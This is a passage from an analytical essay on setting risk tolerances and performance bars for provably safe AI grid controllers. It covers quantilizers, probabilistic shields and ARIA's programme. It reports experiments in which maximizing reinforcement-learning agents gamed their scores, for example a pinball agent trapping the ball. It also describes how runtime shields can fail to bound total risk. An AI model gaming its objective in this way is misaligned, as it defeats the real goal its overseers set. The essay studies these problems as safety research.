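| Cost–benefit analysis | once in 400 years |
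| Driverless-car survey, tolerable level | once in 400–500 years |
| Aviation, all system failures (10⁻⁷ per hour) | once in 1,140 years |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | once in 3,200 years |
| Driverless-car survey, stricter level | once in 10,000 years |
| F–N line with a = 1 | once in 10,000 years |
| Aviation, one type of failure (10⁻⁹ per hour) | once in 114,000 years |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of nearly eight million. The first three rows are absurd as grid standards because they limit the risk to each person, and a blackout exposes the whole country. A 1-in-10,000 annual risk for each of 68 million people comes to 6,800 deaths a year. Regulators designed these limits for hazards that expose a small group of people, such as the neighbours of a reactor.

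The last row is also misleading, because aviation regulators apply 10⁻⁹ to each type of failure. A regulator who applied it to a whole controller would be a hundred times stricter than aviation regulators are.

Even without those four rows, the answers range from once in 100 years to once in 10,000 years. In the two rows that depend on costs, the value assigned to a life has little effect on the answer, because deaths make up only 2 percent of the assumed harm. But doubling the estimated economic damage would justify one more halving in each case.

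The strict end of this range would be very hard to prove. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. Guaranteeing no more than one blackout in 10,000 years would require its world model to have an error probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹² per step, even if the controller were perfectly safe within the model.

### Numerical limits for AI

AI companies seldom state how much risk they will tolerate. Most use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model gains a certain ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises these thresholds because they often omit external factors, such as what attackers are trying to do. Without a specific accident or attack in mind, a company can't easily tell how strong its safeguards need to be.

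Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies also set limits on the risk itself. For example, a company might rule that the likelihood of criminals using its system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, though the paper leaves X and Y open. The three consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

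US nuclear regulators take a similar approach when they check the frequency of core damage instead of counting deaths. Engineers can model how core damage leads to a radiation release and then to deaths, but AI researchers have no comparably established way to get from a test of a model's abilities to a probability of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios and making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same verdict.

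In 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of Dalrymple's programme. It wanted to adapt F–N curves, which it calls "societal risk curves", for high-stakes AI, and one project it suggested was to find ways of eliciting them from society. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could use the curves to mandate how often harmful events of each size may happen. For a grid controller, a curve would replace the single δ with several, one for each size of failure.

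### Whether the methods transfer

Aviation regulators could derive their figure from decades of accidents, but advanced AI controllers have no such record. Defenders of numerical limits can point to nuclear power, where regulators set targets for accidents that had rarely or never happened, and engineers estimated their frequencies from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network can't be broken down in that way, but a guaranteed-safe controller would have a proof instead, and the grid model around it could use real records of power-station failures. The lack of statistics is a much bigger problem for a general-purpose AI that could act almost anywhere.

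The nuclear regulator ONR also does not use its risk framework for security, because numerical estimates don't work well for threats from an intelligent adversary who acts deliberately. The same reasoning applies to people who misuse AI, and would apply to an AI that worked against its operators. A proof avoids part of the problem because it can cover every input an attacker might choose without anyone estimating how likely each one is, but it can't cover an attack that the world model leaves out.

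Some AI researchers also worry about harms with no upper limit short of human extinction. If HSE's F–N line is extended to 8 billion deaths, the tolerable frequency is about once in 800 billion years with a slope of 1, and 160 million times lower with a slope of 2. The two slopes differ only by a factor of two at 100 deaths, but at 8 billion the answer depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice of slope, and no one could check either figure. HSE accepts that society may refuse some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. The best reply for defenders of this method is to limit what a system can do. A controller that can only operate a grid can cause a terrible blackout, but the damage is limited, and an F–N line is usable within that limit.

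The British framework assumes that people tolerate a risk in return for some benefit. That is reasonable for a national grid, since nearly everyone exposed to a blackout also uses the electricity, but less so for a general-purpose AI that could harm people in countries where few use it. Defenders can reply that HSE's upper limit already allows for this, because it is ten times stricter for the public than for workers and normally applies however large the benefits are. But a limit on individual risk would still permit a great many deaths if the whole world were exposed, as the blackout example showed for one country.

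Limits on added risk, such as the example from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, also need a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, AI developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance. The choice matters most when the baseline is the systems already on sale. If each new system may raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points above that level, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Ten successive releases could all pass and together raise the chance by one percentage point. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this.

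## What a performance bar is and what it is set against

A buyer or regulator sets a performance bar, t, by choosing a measure, such as the annual cost of balancing the grid, and a level. A fixed bar states the level as a number, as in "no more than £200 million a year". A relative bar bases the level on the performance of something else, such as the people now doing the job or a rival's product, and changes when that performance does.

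Investors use both kinds of bar. *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, a finance paper, rates investments by how well they reach an aspiration level, which can be a fixed target or a competing benchmark. It argues that people often find it much more natural to specify such a level than their tolerance for risk. If buyers of AI controllers are similar, they may choose the performance bar t first and then set the violation tolerance δ to suit it.

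### Four bars for one grid

Suppose a grid's human operators spend £210 million a year on controls. The cheapest controller that meets the safety tolerance would spend £170 million, and the best unrestricted AI, which has no safety proof, would spend £160 million. A regulator could ask for one of four things: a fixed level of £200 million, parity with the human operators, an improvement on the current system, or parity with the best unrestricted AI.

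A rival firm then releases an uncertified AI that would spend only £140 million. The human operators start using its forecasts and cut their own spending to £190 million. Finally, the grid installs a certified controller that spends £175 million.

| Highest cost allowed (£ million) | At the start | Rival AI released | Operators use its forecasts | Certified controller installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
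| Fixed level | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Parity with human operators | 210 | 210 | 190 | 190 |
| Improvement on the current system | under 210 | under 210 | under 190 | under 175 |
| Parity with the best unrestricted AI | 160 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

The two middle bars are almost the same until the grid installs its first AI controller. After that, "better than the current system" means better than the controller already installed, so each purchase makes the bar harder for the next controller to meet. If certified controllers still can't do better than £170 million, the slack under this bar falls from £40 million to £5 million.

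With the same technology, the best certified controller can match the best unrestricted one only where meeting the safety tolerance doesn't reduce performance, because a developer who ignores the tolerance can choose any controller that a careful developer could, and many others. In practice, certified controllers could compare better, because operators who don't trust an uncertified AI might hold extra reserve in case it fails, and a proof might let them hold less.

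Fixed bars have problems too. Once the human operators spend only £190 million, a £200 million bar would admit a controller that does worse than they do. If new wind farms made balancing harder for everyone, the same bar might exclude every controller, whereas a bar set relative to human operators would adjust. There are good reasons to use a relative bar, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

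### The bars in ARIA's programme

ARIA's original programme used several relative performance bars. Dalrymple designed its machine-learning strand to challenge the claim that provably safe AI would not be economically competitive. Researchers had to train a controller in simulation that performed better and was more resilient to adverse events than "non-certified baselines". The programme as a whole aimed to demonstrate an improvement on existing operations.

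Dalrymple's wider strategy also needed safe AI to deliver more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value while research continued. He linked this condition to a model of rivals deciding whether to cooperate. He funded practical applications because, he argued, safety does not matter unless a system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives".

All of these criteria compare the safe system with something else. The thesis includes some fixed amounts, such as benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but they describe how valuable an application should be, not how well a controller must perform in it. Because these criteria are relative, a safe controller may have to do more to count as a success when a rival improves uncertified AI.

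How much more a controller must save depends on how high the bar is set. In the grid example, the unrestricted AI at first saves £50 million a year compared with the human operators, so a 5 percent bar is £2.5 million. The rival's release raises the saving to £70 million and the bar to £3.5 million. A certified controller that saves £40 million passes easily both times. A 60 percent bar would rise from £30 million to £42 million, and the same controller would pass before the release but fail after it. Dalrymple applied his 5 percent to AI as a whole, not to single controllers, but the example shows that a controller can clear a relative bar by a wide margin even after the bar rises.

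Defenders of the programme can reply that the target was set for a research demonstration, not for deployment. ARIA had to persuade sceptics, and a safe controller that performed worse than ordinary software would have persuaded few of them. A regulator could later accept much lower performance.

The programme's history supports this reply. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped team selection for the machine-learning strand because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and would probably supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. Ammann moved the strand's £18 million to other work in her 2026 thesis, which contains neither the 5 percent condition nor the requirement to beat uncertified baselines. She wants "credible proof points" that users can compare with existing baselines, and she plans to keep revising what counts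 as ambitious. ARIA could drop its strictest comparisons without changing the definition of a guaranteed-safe system.

The reply works less well against the remark about acceptable substitutes, which is about adoption. Buyers will compare a safe controller with their other options regardless of what a research funder asks for, so the bar depends on those options. Dalrymple looked for applications where unreliability was already keeping AI out. There, the alternative is the present system, which costs £210 million in the grid example. If operators came to trust uncertified AI and regulators allowed it, that AI would become the alternative, at a cost of £140 million.

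### A standard that follows the best product

Since 1998, Japan's Top Runner standards have based energy-efficiency bars on the best product on the market. As Kim (2025) describes in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, officials find the most efficient product in a category, allow for expected technical progress and set a target for three to ten years later. Manufacturers that miss the target can face public announcements, orders and fines. The scheme now covers 32 kinds of product.

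The target can exceed the performance of anything on sale. According to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 standards for small air conditioners were 3 to 4 percent above the best models of 2005, an improvement judged feasible in discussions with stakeholders.

The table compares the efficiency gains that officials expected with those that manufacturers achieved. The rows that begin in 1997 or 1998 come from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006) by Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ), and the others come from Kim.

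| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |

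bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency, lists an expected gain of 35 percent and an actual gain of 48 percent across 13 product groups. Kim writes that every category beat expectations, but the small air conditioners in Kim's table did not. Air conditioners had improved by two-thirds in the first round, so the easiest gains may already have been made.

The United Nations' *Top Runner Program* describes a cycle in which labels and publicity push companies to build more efficient models, and the best of those become the starting point for the next standard. These figures can't show how much of the improvement the scheme caused, because we don't know how much efficiency would have improved in Japan without it. Officials may also have set their expectations low, since they consult the industry about what is feasible.

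The rule is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each manufacturer's average, weighted by sales. IEA's *Top Runner Programme* notes that a company can keep selling products that fall below the standard if it also sells enough that exceed it. Manufacturers also have years to prepare.

If a regulator applied the rule to grid controllers and required costs 3 percent below those of the best certified controller, the limit would be about £165 million, and every certified controller now available would fail. Developers would have to search for something better, which is the pressure that satisficing was supposed to relieve. That search does little harm when the goal is a refrigerator that uses less electricity, because a meter can measure the result. But a controller that finds savings in a flawed world model could pass every check made against that model and still damage the grid.

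### When more performance stops helping

In some tasks, performance has a maximum. A voltage controller has to keep the voltage within limits, and once it always does so, no competing controller can do better. Even a bar set at the best available performance would then stop rising, and many different controllers might meet it.

Trading profit has no such ceiling. If a firm uses an AI to buy and sell electricity, each extra pound of profit is worth as much to the firm as the last. Rivals also affect the result directly, because a faster trader can take the best deals first. If rivals improve, the firm's AI may have to improve too just to keep meeting a fixed target of £10 million in profit.

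Many real jobs combine the two. A grid operator has to keep the frequency within its legal limits, which saturates, and keep costs down, which saturates only when the cost reaches zero. If every controller on sale kept the frequency within limits, buyers would compare them on cost. Whether a task saturates therefore depends partly on what the buyer measures. A hospital that asked an insulin pump to keep a patient's blood sugar in a healthy range would set a saturating task. If it ranked pumps by how little blood sugar varied within that range, manufacturers would have a reason to keep improving them.

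### Setting an upper limit as well

An ordinary performance bar sets only a minimum, so a controller that maximizes performance passes, as does one that barely meets the bar. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces this minimum with an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable results with limits on every side, and does not assume that more of any measured quantity is always better. In one of its examples, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each, and buying an eleventh would miss the target.

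For the grid, the aspiration could be an expected cost between £180 million and £200 million a year. The chance of a safety violation could be part of the same aspiration. If v is 1 in a year with a violation and 0 in any other year, its expected value is the probability of a violation, so the whole requirement is

180 ≤ E[cost] ≤ 200 and E[v] ≤ δ.

The agent plans with a world model. It first calculates the expected results of a few reference policies, one more than the number of things it measures. With two measures, the results of the three policies form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any expected result inside the triangle by mixing the policies. At each step it chooses some candidate actions, gives each its own target, and sets the probability of taking each one so that the average of the targets stays inside the aspiration set. After it observes the outcome, it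 moves the target, and shrinks it if necessary, so that the target can still be reached from the new state.

Dima and colleagues prove that this method always meets an achievable aspiration if the world model is correct, and they describe this as a verifiable guarantee in the sense of guaranteed-safe AI. The computation needed to prepare grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Many courses of action usually satisfy the aspiration, so the agent can choose among them using extra safety criteria, such as preferring more conservative behaviour. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a related agent that uses a neural network to learn a policy for the same kind of goal.

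The guarantee covers only averages. A controller that tossed a coin between a £170 million policy and a £210 million policy would have an expected cost of £190 million, which meets the aspiration even though neither policy does alone. The extra safety criteria can discourage such gambles, but they are rules of thumb with no guarantee. The proof also assumes a finite world that the agent can observe fully and that never returns to an earlier state, and a real grid is much harder to model this way.

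A lower limit on cost would also be hard to defend to customers. If the regulator set the minimum at £180 million a year and a certified controller could run the grid for £170 million, customers would pay at least £10 million a year more for a precaution whose benefit they could not see. If competition then led buyers to insist on matching an unrestricted AI's cost of £160 million, no controller could meet both their requirement and the regulator's.

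### Fixing the bar and preparing for more futures

In robust satisficing, designers still set a minimum acceptable outcome, but they then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this as an alternative to maximizing expected value when the future is too uncertain for reliable probabilities.

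Suppose two certified controllers would have these annual costs in four possible futures.

| Future | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | £170 million | £190 million |
| Cold winter with little wind | £230 million | £198 million |
| Jump in gas prices | £240 million | £199 million |
| Surge in demand | £215 million | £210 million |

A buyer who planned only for an ordinary year would choose A. If the bar is fixed at £200 million, A meets it in one future and B meets it in three, so a robust satisficer would choose B. B performs worse than A in the ordinary year but still meets the bar, and in exchange it performs better in the hard years.

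In practice, analysts often use a relative bar instead. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation that tests policies in large numbers of simulated futures. One early study compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. It scored each policy by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy in the same future. A policy is robust if its regret is small in most futures, and analysts let decision-makers choose how small it must be.

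A bar based on regret depends on which competitors the buyer includes in the comparison. If the buyer accepts a regret of up to £20 million, B passes in all four futures and A in two. Suppose the buyer then adds an uncertified AI that would cost £30 million less than B in every future. B's regret becomes £30 million in all four, so it fails in each. A still passes in the ordinary year, where its regret is £10 million. A now ranks above B, although it is the more fragile controller and neither has changed. Under the fixed bar, B would still win by three futures to one.

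Mogensen and Thorstad reject using regret to define "good enough". One of their two challenges to robust satisficing itself is that counting futures may amount to treating them as equally likely, although the method is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. In the grid example, adding three futures in which A met the £200 million bar and B did not would make A the winner, however unlikely those futures were.

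Their other challenge is that robustness doesn't require satisficing. A designer could look for the option that is best in the largest number of futures, which is still optimizing. They suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. An option gets one vote for each future in which it is good enough, and the option with the most votes wins.

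Robust satisficing still maximizes the number of futures in which a controller passes. The search can go no further once a controller passes in all of them. But a developer could design a controller around the listed futures and leave it fragile in others, so a regulator might keep some of the test cases secret.

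## When a rising performance bar turns satisficing into maximization

A rising performance bar, t, turns satisficing into maximization once it reaches the feasible maximum, V*(δ). This is the highest expected performance of any controller whose probability of violation is at most δ. When the slack, V*(δ) − t, falls to zero, only a controller that achieves this maximum passes.

### Two policies and a lottery

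Suppose policy A scores 100 points for performance and never violates the safety specification. Policy B scores 130 but has a violation probability of 10⁻³ a year. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, B fails by a factor of ten, but an operator could still use it occasionally by drawing lots at the start of each year. If the draw picks B with probability p, then

expected score = 100 + 30p and probability of violation = p × 10⁻³.

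The tolerance limits p to 0.1, so the best mixture scores 103.

| Performance bar | Values of p that pass at δ = 10⁻⁴ | Slack | Smallest δ that makes the bar reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 10% | 3 | 0 |
| 101 | 3.3% to 10% | 2 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 103 | exactly 10% | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 115 | none | −12 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 130 | none | −27 | 10⁻³ |

Only the constrained maximizer, the mixture that uses up the whole tolerance, meets a bar of 103. A buyer who insists on 115 has to accept a tolerance five times looser, 5 × 10⁻⁴, and still has no slack, because 115 is the most that tolerance allows. To get back five points of slack, the buyer would have to loosen the tolerance further, to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴.

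A regulator might object to the lottery because the public faces ten times the tolerated risk in any year when the draw picks B, and only the average over draws is acceptable. If every policy had to pass by itself, V*(δ) would stay at 100 for any tolerance below 10⁻³ and jump to 130 at 10⁻³, so even a bar of 101 would require a tolerance of 10⁻³. In practice, developers can often create policies between A and B without a lottery by gradually adjusting a controller's caution, for example by changing how much reserve it holds.

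### The exchange rate between the two numbers

Up to a tolerance of 10⁻³, the example's feasible maximum is

V*(δ) = 100 + 30,000δ.

Its slope is 30,000 points per unit of probability, or 3 points for every 10⁻⁴. Economists call this slope the constraint's shadow price, which is how much performance a slightly looser constraint would add. Once the slack has run out, raising the bar by one point requires another 1/30,000 of violation probability. Above 10⁻³ the shadow price is zero, because B already passes and no better policy exists.

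The exchange rate usually changes along the curve. Suppose a developer finds policy C, which scores 120 with a violation probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The operator would then mix A with C to meet a bar below 120, and mix C with B to meet a bar above 120.

| Performance bar | Smallest δ with A, B and C | Extra δ for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| 115 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
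| 125 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

With lotteries allowed, the curve can flatten as δ grows but can never get steeper, because a mixture of the policies at the two ends of a steepening stretch would beat the policies in the middle. So if the technology does not change while the bar rises in equal steps, each step requires a concession on safety at least as large as the last. New technology creates slack. Policy C raises the ceiling at δ = 10⁻⁴ from 103 to 110, so a bar of 103 goes from no slack to seven points.

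A regulator can use the shadow price to check whether a bar is worth its risk. Suppose one violation does as much harm as losing 20,000 points. Moving from A to C gains 20 points and adds 4 points of expected harm (2 × 10⁻⁴ × 20,000). Moving from C to B gains another 10 points but adds 16 points of expected harm, so C is the sensible place to stop. A buyer who sets the bar at 125 implicitly treats a violation as doing at most 12,500 points of harm. NESO's cost per frequency fall prevented is the same kind of price, in pounds.

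Some training methods use the price directly. In a Lagrangian method, the developer trains a controller to maximize

performance − λ × probability of violation,

where λ is the price of a violation. With λ at 20,000, C comes out best, at 116 points against 110 for B and 100 for A. With λ at 10,000, B wins by 120 to 118. The choice jumps from C to B when λ passes 12,500, so no setting of λ reliably picks out a mixture with a violation probability of, say, 4 × 10⁻⁴. Difficulties like this may be part of the reason why Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, describe Lagrangian methods as needing intricate tuning.

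### How unusual an acceptable controller is

Slack measures how far a controller may fall short of the best, but not how strange it has to be to pass. Strangeness matters because strange controllers are more likely to exploit mistakes in the world model. To measure it, a regulator needs a base distribution over ordinary, trusted policies, such as those experienced grid engineers might write. The acceptable share, q, is the fraction of the base distribution that meets the performance bar.

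Suppose the scores of ordinary policies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Performance bar | Acceptable share q | Average score of policies that pass | 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 16% | 115 | 6 |
| 120 | 2.3% | 124 | 44 |
| 130 | 0.13% | 133 | 741 |

If a developer drew policies from the base distribution until one passed, it would take 1/q draws on average. The same number, 1/q, also limits how much worse the unmodelled costs can get. Jessica Taylor proved this limit for an agent she called a quantilizer, which ranks the options in the base distribution by expected performance and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the quantilizer when it announced her work in *New paper* (2015). Drawing until a policy passes amounts to the same procedure, with q set by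 the performance bar.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key step of the proof. Let D(a) be the probability of policy a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that the performance measure and the world model leave out, as long as it is never negative. Then

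E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely policies, one of which would do 1,000 units of hidden damage while the rest would do none. The expected damage from a random pick is 1 unit. A developer who picks at random from the top 100 faces an expected damage of 10 units if the harmful policy is among them and zero if it isn't. A developer who always takes the top policy faces 1,000 units of damage if that policy is the harmful one and zero if it isn't.

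In the normal-distribution example, raising the bar from 110 to 130 adds about 18 points to the average score and multiplies the upper bound on the risk of disaster by nearly 120. If ordinary policies carry a hidden disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the bound is about 0.06 percent a year at a bar of 110, 0.44 percent at 120 and 7.4 percent at 130.

### When the bound holds

The bound is a worst case, reached only if all the hidden cost lies in the policies that pass. If hidden costs are unrelated to performance, selecting for performance leaves them at the base level however high the bar is. If careful engineering produces both good performance and few hidden faults, a higher bar could reduce hidden costs. The worrying case is when hidden damage makes the high scores possible, as when savings come from battery wear that the model leaves out.

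The bound also applies only to developers who choose a policy at random from the base distribution. Most instead train a network to score well, which can produce a policy that no engineer would have written. Carey shows that if a strategy can pick an action with zero probability under the base distribution, its hidden losses have no limit. The bound therefore doesn't cover a trained controller that barely clears a bar of 110, even though 16 percent of ordinary policies would also clear it. To use the bound, the developer would have to give up some control over which passing policy to deploy.

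Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee too. Suppose ordinary policies lose 1 unit on average through effects that the performance measure leaves out. That average might hide large gains and larger losses. Carey extends Taylor's bound to cases in which the hidden effect of any one policy can be a benefit of up to b units. If the average hidden loss is k, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most

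k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1, b = 10 and q = 0.1, the limit rises from 10 units to 100. The loss reaches that limit when 90 percent of ordinary policies each bring a hidden benefit of 10 and the top tenth each do 100 units of damage, for an average loss of 1. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden losses are bounded, Carey proves that only imitating the base distribution (q = 1) has any guarantee. If losses are bounded but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximization, depending on the numbers.

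The bound can also help to set the bar. If ordinary policies have a hidden risk c and the regulator will accept a hidden risk r, the acceptable share q must be at least c/r. If c is 1 in 10,000 and r is 1 in 100, q must be at least 1 percent, so the highest safe bar is about 123. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and then raises the question of how to estimate the expected error or choose the acceptable risk level. The methods from nuclear power and aviation could help to choose r. Estimating c is harder because it is the risk from what the model leaves out, and engineers can only look for it in the records of ordinary policies.

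### When slack and share disagree

Suppose a new algorithm raises the feasible maximum from 140 to 200, and the bar rises from 110 to 130, perhaps because a rival has released something better.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible maximum | 140 | 200 |
| Performance bar | 110 | 130 |
| Slack | 30 | 70 |
| Acceptable share | 16% | 0.13% |
| Worst-case factor for hidden cost | 6 | 741 |

Ordinary policies are as good as before, but almost none now pass. The slack has more than doubled, so a regulator who watched only that number would wrongly conclude that developers were under less pressure to maximize.

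The opposite can also happen. If a stricter tolerance δ lowers the feasible maximum from 140 to 112 and the bar stays at 110, the slack falls from 30 points to 2, while 16 percent of ordinary policies still meet the bar. Not all of them would pass the verifier. If only one in ten did, 1.6 percent of ordinary policies would meet both requirements, and the factor for hidden costs would rise from 6 to 63. A stricter δ reduces the violations that the model can predict, but it can also loosen the bound on unpredictable ones by making acceptable policies rarer.

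Slack depends on the single best policy allowed, so one high-scoring but bizarre policy that no one would deploy can raise V*(δ) without changing anything else. The share reflects the whole range of ordinary practice, but someone has to decide which policies count as ordinary. If engineers improve and their average score rises to 120, 16 percent of ordinary policies again meet a bar of 130. The factor is really back to 6 only if the new ordinary policies deserve as much trust as the old ones.

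### Each generation as the next one's base

A developer could simply treat the last generation of accepted controllers as the new base distribution. They are already in service and people are used to them. But the accepted controllers were themselves a selected group, so the worst-case factors multiply. Applying Carey's inequality k times gives

Q_k(a) ≤ D(a)/qᵏ,

so after k generations the expected hidden cost can be up to (1/q)ᵏ times the original level. The table takes the top 16 percent in each generation, always ranked by the same score.

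| Generation | Bar on the original scale | Factor compared with the last generation | Factor compared with the original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 120 | 6 | 40 |
| 3 | 127 | 6 | 250 |
| 4 | 132 | 6 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 137 | 6 | 9,900 |

A regulator who compared each generation only with the one before would approve the same modest step five times. If the original policies had a hidden risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the upper bound on risk after five generations would be about 99 percent, which is almost no protection. If the developers also added new kinds of policies, the original bound would not cover them in any generation.

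Evidence from use can stop the risk from compounding across generations. If the first generation runs long enough to show that its hidden risk is still 1 in 10,000, the second generation's factor of 6 applies to that figure. Operators would need about 30,000 controller-years without a disaster to show this with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100,000 copies would reach that total in under four months, but the copies share their faults, so the lack of a disaster might only mean that the triggering conditions had not yet come up.

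The same multiplication can happen inside a single controller. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a controller picks from the top tenth separately at each of six decisions, some sequences of actions can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas the factor stays at 10 if it picks a whole policy once and follows it.

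### Raising the bar in experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from the real goal. One agent had to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward and stay up, but it was scored on how far it leaned. In a pinball game, the agent scored the usual points, but the designer also wanted it to avoid trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

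The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction q of human games, with q ranging from a half to a hundredth. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents maximized the score instead. In all three tasks, the maximizers gamed the score and did badly at the real goal. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better at the real goal in each task.

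The quantilizers had less success against plain imitation of all the human games. In the hopping robot task, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better than imitation, but the more lenient ones barely improved on it. In the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Lowering q raised the official score in the car and robot tasks, with no clear trend in pinball. So a higher bar often improved measured performance, but real performance clearly benefited in only one of the three tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only in pinball. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of games and only approximated the ideal method.

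### Enforcing a tolerance while the agent runs

Other researchers control the tolerance through a shield, a program that blocks an agent's riskier actions as it runs. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate, for each available action, the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it. They then compare that figure with the safest action's. With a strictness setting s between 0 and 1, the shield allows an action only if

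s × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action.

If the safest action has a risk of 0.1 percent, s = 0.5 allows actions with risks of up to 0.2 percent, and s = 0.1 allows up to 1 percent. The shield allows only the safest actions at s = 1 and blocks nothing at s = 0.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on the arcade game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots. In both, the shielded agents violated the safety requirement less often and performed better than unshielded ones, after orders of magnitude fewer rounds of training. These results are consistent with the trade-off curve, because V*(δ) describes a perfect optimizer. A constraint can never raise the best achievable performance, but a learning agent usually falls well short of it. An agent that keeps dying learns little, so blocking its worst moves can improve both its safety and its score. The trade-off between safety and performance should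 therefore matter most for developers already close to the curve. Jansen and colleagues also warn that a shield can restrict exploration and leave the agent with a worse policy.

A shield of this kind limits the risk of each action relative to the alternatives, but those small risks can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such shields do not keep the total probability of violation below any chosen limit. It also proves that no shield can guarantee a limit without interfering with at least one safe policy.

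In their counterexample, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to disaster, and the tolerated probability of disaster is 50 percent. An agent that would take the dangerous exit in only one of the rooms stays within the tolerance, but one that would take it in both is certain to meet disaster. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered, so it can't tell the two agents apart. To be safe, it has to block the dangerous exit in at least one room, and this interferes with an agent that would take the dangerous exit only in that room and so was within the tolerance.

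Enforcement can therefore reduce the slack. If the dangerous exit yields more reward in the first room than in the second, and the shield happens to allow it only in the second, the agent performs worse than the tolerance would have permitted. Heck and colleagues tested a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the agent will behave as dangerously as possible in situations the shield doesn't observe. It allowed the same actions as a classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk, so the agent gained nothing from the extra tolerance. Shields they built gradually while the agent ran kept the guarantee and were significantly more permissive. If a buyer's bar is close to V*(δ), a shielded controller would need a shield of that quality to pass.

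Some shields loosen the risk tolerance automatically. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield normally allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next few steps below a threshold. When no action is safe enough, it allows those within a fixed margin of the safest. With a threshold of 1 percent and a margin of 1 percentage point, an agent whose safest action carried a 5 percent risk could choose any action with a risk of up to 6 percent. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule, and its test of an action also ignores past risk, so an agent that has just taken one risky action may take another. This fallback is practical because the agent has to do something even in a bad situation. But it makes the threshold partly relative, so a certificate that quoted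 only the 1 percent would be misleading.

Sharpless and colleagues avoid trading safety against performance at a fixed price. They define one threshold for reward and another for penalty, and measure how far the agent clears each one. In one version of the problem, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid hazards both before and after getting there. Its value is

min(best reward margin reached, worst safety margin encountered),

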